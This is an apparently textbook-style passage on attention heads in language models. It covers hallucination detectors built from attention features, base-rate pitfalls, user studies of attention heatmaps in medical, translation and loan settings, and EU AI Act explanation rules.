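### Whether a diagnosis survives fine-tuning

Developers often build a new model by fine-tuning an existing one, and it would save work if the important heads stayed the same. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this with a "truth score" for each head in *The Truth Stays in the Family*. They gave a model some context, a question and an answer, and trained a simple classifier to tell from the head's output whether the answer was true or hallucinated. Each head's score is the classifier's accuracy on new examples.

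On comparable data, the scores of a language model and the vision-language models built from it had correlations of 0.77 to 0.98. When the models were scored on different datasets, the correlations between Vicuna-7B and its LLaVA descendants were still 0.51 to 0.64. Those between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B were at most 0.08. Fine-tuning had also changed the heads' weights very little.

The ranking of heads therefore largely survives, as it did for the retrieval heads in an earlier section. It is less certain whether a repair also survives. Choi and colleagues amplified the outputs of high-scoring heads, using scores from either the original language model or the vision-language model. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the image.

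| Model | No repair | Language model's scores | Own scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.0 | 17.4 | 21.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 13.4 | 11.2 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct | 13.2 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-Omni | 11.4 | 10.8 | 11.0 |

The inherited scores helped every model by this measure, and for three of them worked better than the model's own scores. But in Qwen2.5-VL-Omni, the share of object mentions that were hallucinated rose from 5.3 to 5.9 percent. A developer can reasonably start from the parent model's list of heads, but has to repeat the tests for benefits and side effects. Examining the parent also can't reveal a fault that fine-tuning introduced.

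### How the loop goes wrong

With a thousand heads and few examples, some heads will seem involved in a fault by chance. If none of LLaVA's 1,024 heads had anything to do with hallucination, a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate would still flag about 51 of them. There can also be far fewer faulty examples than inputs. In the main LLaVA test, 37 percent of captions contained an imagined object, and at that rate the 200 images used for the search would yield only about 74 faulty captions. Screening by ablation rules out some of the falsely flagged heads, especially if it uses new examples.

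Redundant heads and self-repair can cause the opposite error, in which a search that ablates one head at a time rejects heads that matter. Testing every pair isn't practical, since 1,024 heads form more than 500,000 pairs. It takes fewer tests to ablate a large group and, if the fault disappears, keep dividing the group for as long as ablating a smaller part still removes the fault. Programmers use a similar method, called delta debugging, to find which part of an input makes a program crash.

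A repair can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another, with little change in the overall score. Choi and colleagues tested their method on questions about whether an object is in a picture. On one set, amplifying heads by the inherited scores raised the share of present objects that LLaVA-1.5 recognised from 87.8 to 90.1 percent, but overall accuracy fell from 86.3 to 85.7 percent. The model must have answered "yes" more often when the object was absent, which is the error the method was meant to reduce. The adapter for LLaVA's captions had the opposite effect, reducing imagined objects but increasing omissions. Which error is more acceptable depends on the use, so a developer should measure both and set a limit for each before choosing the strength of the repair.

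## Using attention to flag wrong outputs

As the reasoning experiments in the previous section showed, a repair that runs while a model is answering works best if the system knows where the errors are. Researchers therefore train small classifiers to estimate from attention weights whether an output is wrong. Most follow the same procedure:

1. Collect outputs from the model and label each one, or each passage in it, as correct or wrong.
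2. Compute one or more numbers, called features, from each head's attention weights, and average them over the tokens of the passage.
3. Train a classifier on the features. This is usually logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.
4. On separate examples, choose the probability of error above which the system flags an output.
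5. Test the detector on new data. Examples that share a document or an image must not appear in both training and test data.

Researchers usually report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Where the attention goes

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, wanted to detect statements that a supplied document doesn't support. They suspected that a model invents more when it attends less to the document and more to its own text. For a document of $N$ tokens followed by $n$ generated ones, they compute each head's average weight per token on each part, and then the lookback ratio:

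$$\bar a_{\text{doc}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \le N} a_{ij}, \qquad \bar a_{\text{own}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j > N} a_{ij}, \qquad \text{LR} = \frac{\bar a_{\text{doc}}}{\bar a_{\text{doc}} + \bar a_{\text{own}}}$$

Suppose a head gives a total weight of 0.8 to a 400-token document and 0.2 to the 50 tokens written so far. The average weights per token are 0.002 and 0.004, so the ratio is 0.33, even though most of the weight is on the document. A head that attended equally to every token would have a ratio of 0.5. The first token counts as part of the document, so an attention sink there raises the ratio.

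Chuang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from supplied passages. GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts of the output, and its judgements matched people's 97 percent of the time in a sample of 70 summaries. The classifier received the ratios of all 1,024 heads. On the questions, it had an AUROC of 0.912 when given the start and end of each span to judge, and 0.871 when it judged windows of eight tokens. A classifier that used the residual stream at layer 28 instead scored 0.914 and 0.973, so attention wasn't the better signal on data similar to the training data.

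A high ratio didn't always indicate a correct statement. In some heads it indicated an error, and the classifier needed both kinds of head.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a similar method for vision-language models in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*. They divide each head's attention among the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own output, and record the head's usual shares at correct words. The detector then measures how far the shares at a new word differ from the usual ones. If a head normally gives the image 0.40 of its attention, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a share of 0.25 is three standard deviations below normal. The final version does the same with ratios between the shares, which gives three numbers per head.

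Across six models and four benchmarks, Role-Break had an average AUROC of 0.932. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Benchmark | Task | Output probability | Last hidden state | Role-Break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes/no questions | 0.933 | 0.952 | 0.970 |
| AMBER | Yes/no questions | 0.905 | 0.971 | 0.981 |
| M-HalDetect | Captions | 0.509 | 0.763 | 0.852 |
| COCO | Captions | 0.486 | 0.884 | 0.929 |

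The raw shares predicted errors about as well as the deviations from each head's normal role did, although the name suggests that the deviations are what matters. The classifier did need a separate set of numbers for each head. When Wang and colleagues averaged the heads in each layer, AUROC on COCO captions fell from 0.93 to 0.82.

### How concentrated the attention is

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, ignores where a head attends and measures only how unevenly. The attention divergence of a row is its distance from a uniform distribution over the $n_i$ available positions:

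$$D_i = \log n_i + \sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij}$$

The divergence is 0 if the head attends equally to everything. Attention sinks distort it, as they do entropy. In the three-token example, turning "The" into a sink raises the divergence from 0.27 to 0.57.

Van Dijk averages each head's divergence over the answer's tokens, then uses the averages to train a form of logistic regression that gives most heads zero weight. The table shows its AUROC for predicting whether an answer is correct.

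| Dataset | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

The signal is spread over many heads. In one TriviaQA test, van Dijk removed the 50 most influential heads from the classifier's inputs, and the AUROC rose from 0.858 to 0.872. No selected head was shared by all three models, and even within one model, no head was selected for all four datasets.

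Some of the signal comes from the question. On TriviaQA, attention within the prompt alone gave an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 for the answer's tokens. Shorter answers were more often correct, and answer length alone would give an AUROC of 0.64.

### The shape of the whole map

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to find the features. The network, AP-MAE, is a vision transformer that learns to fill in missing patches of attention maps, treated as greyscale images. They used it to group each head's maps by pattern. A decision-tree classifier then predicted from these groups whether a code completion was correct.

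The test used three StarCoder2 models, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, completing Java code. Half the completions were wrong, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. AP-MAE's accuracy ranged from 55 to 70 percent depending on the task, which is too low to rely on for any single completion. It was most accurate at predicting whether the largest model had correctly ended a line, and stayed below 60 percent for variable names and text strings.

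### Comparison with simpler signals

Recording the probability that a model assigns to its own output takes almost no extra computation. This probability is often nearly as good as Role-Break at flagging wrong answers to yes/no questions, but it is no better than chance at flagging errors in captions. This may be because a caption can continue in many acceptable ways, which lowers the probability of correct words too.

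On mathematics problems, adding attention to output probability helps flag wrong answers slightly better. More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, compared the two signals in small Qwen2.5 models. Attention features raised the AUROC from 0.690 to 0.699 on school problems and from 0.626 to 0.675 on competition problems. A slightly larger model gained about 0.08 on the competition problems, though on a sample of only 254. Combining both signals worked best.

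Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times. Semantic entropy, a well-known version, groups the answers by meaning and treats disagreement as a sign of error. It typically needs five to ten answers, so it takes far more compute than reading attention weights once, but it doesn't require access to the model's internals. It can't catch an error that the model repeats every time.

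Van Dijk reports 0.78 for attention divergence and 0.70 for semantic entropy on HotpotQA with Mistral 7B, but the semantic entropy figure comes from another paper, and only the attention detector was trained on labelled answers from the same dataset. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same answers and also test the attention detector on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

Detectors also need to be compared with a classifier that never sees the model's internals. Volodichev and colleagues found that on HaluBench, a collection of supported and unsupported answers, a simple word-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.84 without seeing the document, so it must have picked up differences in wording between the supported and unsupported answers. An attention detector could rely on the same differences, and Volodichev and colleagues filtered the dataset before testing theirs.

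### New topics, models and prompt formats

Detectors often perform worse on data that differs from their training data. When Chuang and colleagues trained Lookback Lens on questions and tested it on summaries, its AUROC was 0.853 on marked passages but only 0.661 on eight-token windows, which are closer to real use. The hidden-state classifier scored lower on both, at 0.836 and 0.577. Attention features therefore transferred better, although neither detector worked well on the windows.

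Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, show that an attention score can become worse at flagging wrong answers when topics are mixed. They gave Llama 3.1 8B correct and incorrect numerical answers and calculated how strongly each token attended to itself. For large errors, this score had an AUROC of 0.86 on multiplication, 0.75 on historical dates and 0.65 on counting words. When they pooled the three topics, the AUROC fell to 0.60. The typical score differed so much between topics that a correct answer on one could look like an error on another.

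To solve this, they compared each answer with six altered versions of itself, such as the same number plus 1 or minus 5. For small errors, this raised the pooled AUROC from 0.55 to 0.89. But the method requires extra runs of the model and an answer that is easy to alter, such as a number rather than a paragraph of text.

Applying a classifier to a different model is harder still. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared the lookback ratios of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B at one hallucinated token. Both models have 32 layers of 32 heads, but the correlation between the ratios of heads in the same position was only 0.04. A classifier that relies on head 13 in layer 30 will therefore read an unrelated head in another model. LEMON avoids this by processing all heads in the same way and combining the results regardless of their order within a layer.

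Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained detectors on five language models and tested them on a sixth, rotating through all six. The average AUROC was 0.515 for lookback features, 0.598 for output probability and 0.694 for LEMON. LEMON also uses output probability, and scored 0.656 without it. Chuang and colleagues had earlier transferred a detector from Llama 2 7B to 13B with better results, reaching an AUROC of 0.806 on questions, but those models belong to the same family, and the team had run both models on the same texts to learn how their heads corresponded.

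The link between attention and errors can reverse across models and prompt formats. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) reports that hallucinated answers went with more diffuse attention in most heads of Llama and Mistral, but with more concentrated attention in other models. Wang and colleagues found that the link between image attention and hallucination reversed between yes/no questions and captions. A rule such as "low attention to the image means an error" could therefore flag correct outputs and miss errors when the prompt format changes.

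Some detectors still work in a new setting. *CHORD* (2026) reports that ordinary trained detectors were near chance on a new model family but reached 0.64 to 0.68 when only the benchmark changed. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a detector based on changes in hidden states was trained on trivia questions and had an AUROC of about 0.71 to 0.85 on reading comprehension without retraining. A developer still needs labelled examples from the new setting to check whether a detector works there.

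### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose 5 percent of a model's outputs are wrong, and a detector flags 80 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the correct ones. For 1,000 outputs, this gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flags, 40 are right, or about 30 percent. If half the outputs were wrong, as in the summaries used to train Lookback Lens, 89 percent of the same detector's flags would be right. When 5 percent of outputs are wrong, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10 to about 4 percent, without the detector missing more errors, for half the flags to be right.

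The AUROC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does depend on that, since precision is the share of flags that are right. Role-Break's average AUPRC was 0.970 on yes/no questions but 0.774 on captions.

The error rate in the training data also affects how often a detector raises a flag. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found that a detector trained on summaries with few hallucinations flagged too few outputs, while one trained on answers with many hallucinations flagged too many. The threshold should therefore come from data with about the same error rate as the system will have in use.

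### Uses that tolerate false alarms

A detector like the one in the table would be most useful for deciding which outputs to check. A reviewer could read 135 outputs instead of 1,000 and still see 40 of the 50 errors. The flags could also trigger a slower check, such as repeated sampling, or a repair to the heads. *HALMES* (2026), for example, uses attention features to decide when to intervene in a vision-language model. The detector would be a poor automatic filter, however, because it would delete 95 correct outputs along with the 40 wrong ones.

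Choosing between candidates doesn't require a threshold. Chuang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write eight versions of each eight-token stretch of a summary and kept the one that Lookback Lens scored highest. On a new set of news articles, this raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0 to 58.6 percent, but it required generating much more text.

A detector can also stop an answer before it is finished. LEMON updates its score as the model generates text, and it added 6 to 8 percent to the generation time of Llama 2 13B. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues used LEMON to cut answers short, a smaller share of the remaining text was hallucinated than when they used output probability to keep the same amount of text.

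### Why detection doesn't show cause

A difficult question can cause both unusual attention and a wrong answer, without the unusual attention causing the error. The signal van Dijk found in the prompt alone is compatible with this. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the deviations they measure could cause hallucination, result from it or reflect attempted self-correction.

Katzy and colleagues intervened by zeroing the heads that mattered most to their classifier. They tested this on 1,000 completions that had been correct and 1,000 that had been wrong. The best result was again for line endings in the largest model, where the number of correct completions rose by 271, or 13.6 percent of the total. For text strings, the largest gain was 112. Zeroing too many heads, between 100 and 400 depending on the model and task, made every correct completion wrong and corrected none of the wrong ones.

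Zeroing a few heads whose attention patterns indicated a wrong completion helped, but so did zeroing a few whose patterns indicated a correct one. These results show that the classifier can find influential heads, but not that it can identify which ones cause errors.

The gain also depends on how many completions were initially wrong. An intervention that corrects 35 percent of wrong completions and spoils 8 percent of correct ones would raise accuracy by 13.5 percentage points if half the completions were wrong, but lower it by about 6 points if only 5 percent were.

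## When to show attention to end users

A developer who doubts an attention heatmap can rerun the model, block a head or try other inputs, but a doctor, translator or loan applicant usually has only the output and whatever the interface shows next to it. Whether to show them attention depends on what they have to decide and whether seeing it improves that decision. Researchers can test for improvement by showing attention to some people and not to others.

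### What each group has to decide

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, divide the people who need explanations into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Researchers, engineers | What causes a fault and how to fix it |
| Operators | Doctors, bankers | Whether to act on an output |
| Validators | Auditors, compliance officers | Whether the system is fair, robust and lawful |
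| Subjects | Patients, customers | Whether to accept or contest a decision about them |

Dhar and colleagues say that methods that trace a model's internal parts suit developers. For operators and people affected by a decision, they recommend counterfactuals, which show what change to the input would have changed the output. Operators typically know their subject well but not the model, and the people affected often know little about either. Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, accept that heatmaps help developers notice when a classifier relies on the wrong part of an image, but argue that heatmaps have little value for people unfamiliar with deep learning.

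### Heatmaps that made little difference

*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) tested attention highlighting on realistic medical work. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research abstracts by type of study, such as randomised trial or systematic review. A transformer suggested a type and gave its probability. The interface marked words with high attention by shading the background, darkening the text or drawing a bar under each word. A control version left the text plain.

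The experts did not find the highlighted words very helpful, but their ratings varied with the display. For systematic reviews, shading scored 2.58 out of 5 and bars scored 1.75, although people can usually compare lengths more precisely than shades. The model's probability scored above 4 on average, whichever display the experts used. They felt least frustrated with plain text, although shading required less mental effort.

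With five participants, the small differences mean little. Carvallo and colleagues also averaged all the heads in the model's last layer, so a better choice of heads might have produced more useful highlights. More importantly, they measured how helpful the experts found the highlights, not whether the experts classified more papers correctly.

Akula and Zhu measured how well 180 students with no background in computer vision could predict when a classifier of bird photographs would be right or wrong. Five groups saw heatmaps, each made with a different method, and none did significantly better than the group that saw no explanation. Students did better than the heatmap groups when the explanation named the concepts that had influenced the classifier, or when it showed how a picture would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer.

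In another test, participants compared three classifiers that had given the same correct answers but differed in overall reliability. The explanations based on changes to the picture helped them tell which classifier was more reliable, but heatmaps didn't.

Akula and Zhu call all five kinds of heatmap "attention", but their classifier was a convolutional network without attention heads, so their study is evidence about showing people heatmaps, not about attention weights. They chose image classification because earlier work suggested that heatmaps are faithful there. If they are, even a faithful heatmap may not help the person looking at it.

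In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021), participants saw a picture and a question and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. They were right 57.18 percent of the time without attention maps and 56.87 percent with maps based on a transformer's attention weights. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

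The attention maps were misleading because they looked equally sensible whether the model was right or wrong. Their average rank correlation with human attention maps was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. In one example, the model attended to a dump truck but called it a pickup. Yet participants were more likely to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted the relevant part of the picture.

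### Highlighting that helped

Attention maps did help in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020), which used a similar task. Ninety people in six groups predicted whether a model would answer questions about pictures correctly. All five groups that saw explanations, including one that saw only an attention map, were more accurate than the control group. The difference was statistically significant only when the model was wrong.

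Participants saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn what the maps looked like when the model failed. This may have made the maps more useful. Each group had only 15 people, so a few unusually good participants could have influenced the comparison.

One group could also redraw the attention map and see how the model's answer changed. This group was more confident but less accurate than the other explanation groups, though still more accurate than the control group. Alipour and colleagues suggest that redrawing the map changes only how the model uses the picture, while the answer also depends on how the model processes the question. Participants may have overestimated how much they had learned from controlling one part of the process.

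The same study shows why ratings of helpfulness are poor evidence. People who rated an explanation as more helpful predicted the model's success more accurately when the model was right, but less accurately when it was wrong.

Ray and colleagues improved their display by adding an error map. They trained a separate module to predict when the model would fail, then highlighted the image regions that contributed most to a prediction of failure. They also replaced the averaged attention map, showing one group the single head whose maps best distinguished right answers from wrong ones and another group a map trained to resemble human attention. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

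| Display | All questions | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 57.18 | 64.02 | 49.31 |
| Averaged attention | 56.87 | 63.16 | 49.56 |
| Best single head and error map | 60.00 | 59.53 | 60.42 |
| Human-like attention and error map | 60.13 | 65.21 | 55.06 |

Both new displays raised overall accuracy by about 3 percentage points. With the best single head and the error map, people noticed more failures but also doubted more correct answers. They still got better at telling the two apart. Without maps, they expected a correct answer for 64 percent of the questions the model got right and 51 percent of those it got wrong. With the head and error map, those figures fell to 60 and 40 percent.

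No group saw the best head without an error map, so we can't tell how much choosing a better head contributed. The module that generated the error maps could predict with about 70 percent accuracy whether the model was right. A simple warning based on its prediction might therefore have helped more than either map.

Pazzani and colleagues found that highlighting helped students when it came with labels. They taught 336 students to distinguish similar bird species. After each guess, one group saw the correct species with labelled arrows pointing to its distinguishing features, another saw a heatmap of the same features, and a third saw no explanation. The arrows significantly reduced the number of attempts students needed. The heatmaps, which showed students where to look but not what to notice there, made no significant difference. The researchers had drawn these heatmaps by hand to represent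 a best case.

The same work gives an example of a bird species that birdwatchers identify by two markings. Two networks trained on the same data each relied on a different one of these markings, so even a faithful heatmap from either network would leave out a marking that a learner needs.

The strongest evidence for highlighting comes from experiments with mazes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw an explanation, such as a highlighted route. The researchers measured overreliance, which means agreeing with an AI when it is wrong.

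Explanations made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones, because checking an explanation there took much less effort than solving the maze. Overreliance also fell more when explanations were easier to understand and when correct answers earned higher pay. The highlights didn't come from attention weights, but these experiments show that any highlight has to make checking the answer much easier than working it out to reduce overreliance.

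### Why expertise isn't enough

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that people also tend to believe long, plausible written explanations without examining their accuracy or logic.

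Technical training doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use one of two popular tools that chart how much each input contributes to a prediction. Neither tool used attention. The researchers had planted faults in the data, such as replacing the ages of some high earners with 38. Only four of the 11 noticed that fault, and participants found 2.5 of the study's six issues on average. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the peak at age 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

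Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for use as the other group did. Few people in either group could accurately describe what the charts showed. Developers could misread an attention viewer in the same way, so they too need training and a routine of testing what they see.

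### Two claims a display can make

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. This explains much of the difference between the studies, and it separates two claims that people can use the same highlight to support.

Attention displays can show users that two things correspond. A link can connect a word to its translation, a subtitle can appear as someone says the words, and a box can mark the object that a caption names. Users can check all three by comparing the items, even if they know nothing about the model. Whisper's timestamps and boxes drawn from localization heads are examples.

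The second claim is that the highlighted words or regions caused the model's decision. Checking this requires experiments on the model, so users can't do it just by looking at the highlights.

Other displays also make claims that someone can check, though not always the user:

| Display | Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Word link, subtitle timing or box | These two items correspond | Compare them |
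| Source citation | This passage supports the statement | Read the passage |
| Counterfactual test | This change to the input would change the output | Rerun the model |
| Probability | Outputs with this score are right this often | Count errors over many outputs |
| Heatmap offered as a reason | These parts of the input produced the output | Run experiments on the model |

For a summary or an answer based on documents, a source citation is usually more useful than a heatmap because the reader can check the claim against the cited sentence. But checking takes time, and a citation can't easily show that something is missing from a long document. Even if a passage supports the claim, the model may not have used it. A method such as AT2 could suggest which passages influenced the answer, but the reader would still have to check whether they support it.

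If a box labelled "truck" is in the right place, the user may easily conclude that the answer about the truck is right as well. Ray's participants made this kind of inference from attention maps. The interface therefore has to make clear whether the box shows only where the truck is or also indicates that the answer is right.

### Conditions for showing attention

The evidence suggests five conditions that a display should meet before it reaches end users:

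1. The user has a specific decision to make, and the display gives information that bears on it.
2. The developers have tested the display on the deployed model, in the user's language and on the kind of input the user will have. Good word alignment for French, for example, doesn't guarantee good alignment for Japanese.
3. The user can recognise a wrong display, with much less effort than it would take to do the whole task.
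4. The wording claims no more than the tests have shown. "Corresponding word" is acceptable after an alignment test, but "reason for this translation" is not.
5. In a controlled comparison, people make better decisions with the display than without it. The comparison should also include simpler options, such as a probability or a warning.

Overall accuracy isn't enough to test the last condition. Suppose a model is right in 90 percent of cases. Without a display, users accept 90 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones, so they judge 87 percent of cases correctly. With the display, they accept 96 percent of the right answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones. Their accuracy rises to 90.4 percent, but they catch only 40 percent of the model's errors instead of 60. A trial should therefore report results separately for right and wrong outputs, and include enough wrong ones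 to measure the difference.

### A translator's tool

A professional translator revising a machine translation has to check that each sentence is complete and correct. When the translator points to a word in the draft, the translation tool could highlight the corresponding source word. It could also mark source words that have no counterpart in the draft. If the draft left out the German "nicht" ("not"), the mark would alert the translator to a serious error.

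This display meets the third condition for the translator, who reads both languages and can see at a glance that a link is wrong, but not for a customer who reads only the translation. The developers still have to test the links in each language pair, especially those for names, numbers and negations. Some words, such as articles, often have no counterpart, so marking every unlinked word would produce many false alarms.

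The links could come from a dedicated aligner instead of the translation model's attention if the aligner is more accurate, because they are only meant to show which words correspond. To meet the fifth condition, the developers could give translators drafts with known errors and compare how many they find, and how quickly, with and without the links. A display that helps translators find omissions might also make them less careful about fluent mistranslations, in which every word has a link but one word is wrong.

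### A radiology heatmap

A heatmap over a chest X-ray can be a suggestion of where to look or an explanation of the software's diagnosis. A radiologist can follow and check the suggestion, but can't check the explanation. A highlight over the correct part of the lung doesn't show that the diagnosis is right, just as attention on the truck didn't show that "pickup" was right.

If the software reports that a scan is normal, there may be no particular region to check. A highlight can also distract the user from disease elsewhere in the image. A trial would therefore have to count findings missed outside the highlighted region as well as correct diagnoses inside it.

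The technical evidence also varies between models, so a hospital can't rely on test results from another model. Pazzani and colleagues cite a 2021 study of medical images in which several kinds of heatmap failed important tests of usefulness and robustness. In the more recent tests described earlier, specialised chest X-ray classifiers did better than vision-language models.

A better display would put a box or an arrow on the image with a label such as "possible nodule" and a probability checked on patients like those at the hospital. The experts Pazzani and colleagues interviewed explained images in much the same way, by pointing to a feature and saying what was notable about it. Only developers should see an unlabelled attention heatmap, unless a trial with radiologists shows that it improves their diagnoses.

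### A loan refusal

An applicant who is refused a loan needs to know whether the decision contains an error, whether to contest it and what might change the result. Attention weights over the application form are unsuitable for all three purposes. The applicant can't test whether the highlighted entries affected the decision, and experiments by Pruthi and colleagues demonstrated that a low weight on gender doesn't show that the model ignored it.

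A counterfactual test gives the applicant more useful information than attention does. Suppose the lender reruns the model with a monthly income of €3,000 instead of €2,600, leaves everything else unchanged, and the model now approves the loan. The lender can tell the applicant this, and if the form contained the wrong income, the applicant has a reason to ask for a correction. The applicant can't rerun the model to check the result, but an auditor can.

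Counterfactuals also have limits. Several changes might each reverse a decision, and the lender could choose the least embarrassing one. Some changes are impossible for the applicant to make, and others are unrealistic because one figure can't change without affecting the rest. As with the fairness tests described earlier, changing only the applicant's gender can miss indirect discrimination. The explanation should mention any manual rules or human judgement that contributed to the refusal, and should not promise that a future application with a higher income will succeed.

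### What the law requires

Two articles of the EU's AI Act apply directly to these cases, and neither requires attention maps. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that include information such as the system's accuracy and known limitations. A heatmap could be part of this information, but it couldn't replace the rest.

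The 2026 amendment, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing a person's creditworthiness. For high-risk systems that are part of products regulated under Annex I, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. Annex I includes medical devices (Council of the EU, 2026), so the later date applies to most high-risk radiology software. An ordinary translation tool is generally not high-risk.

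Article 86 lets people ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" (as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*) and of the main elements of the decision. An attention heatmap alone would be unlikely to satisfy this for a refused loan, because it explains neither how the lender used the model nor what other factors affected the decision. Article 86 doesn't cover a radiology system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

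The amendment left Article 86 unchanged, but the right has little practical effect yet. The Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). However, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, as a Council of the EU working paper on the proposed amendment notes. For loan decisions, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027.

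Even then, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. The General Data Protection Regulation already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind fully automated decisions with significant effects. In a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could instead explain how much the result would have changed with different personal data, which a counterfactual test measures.
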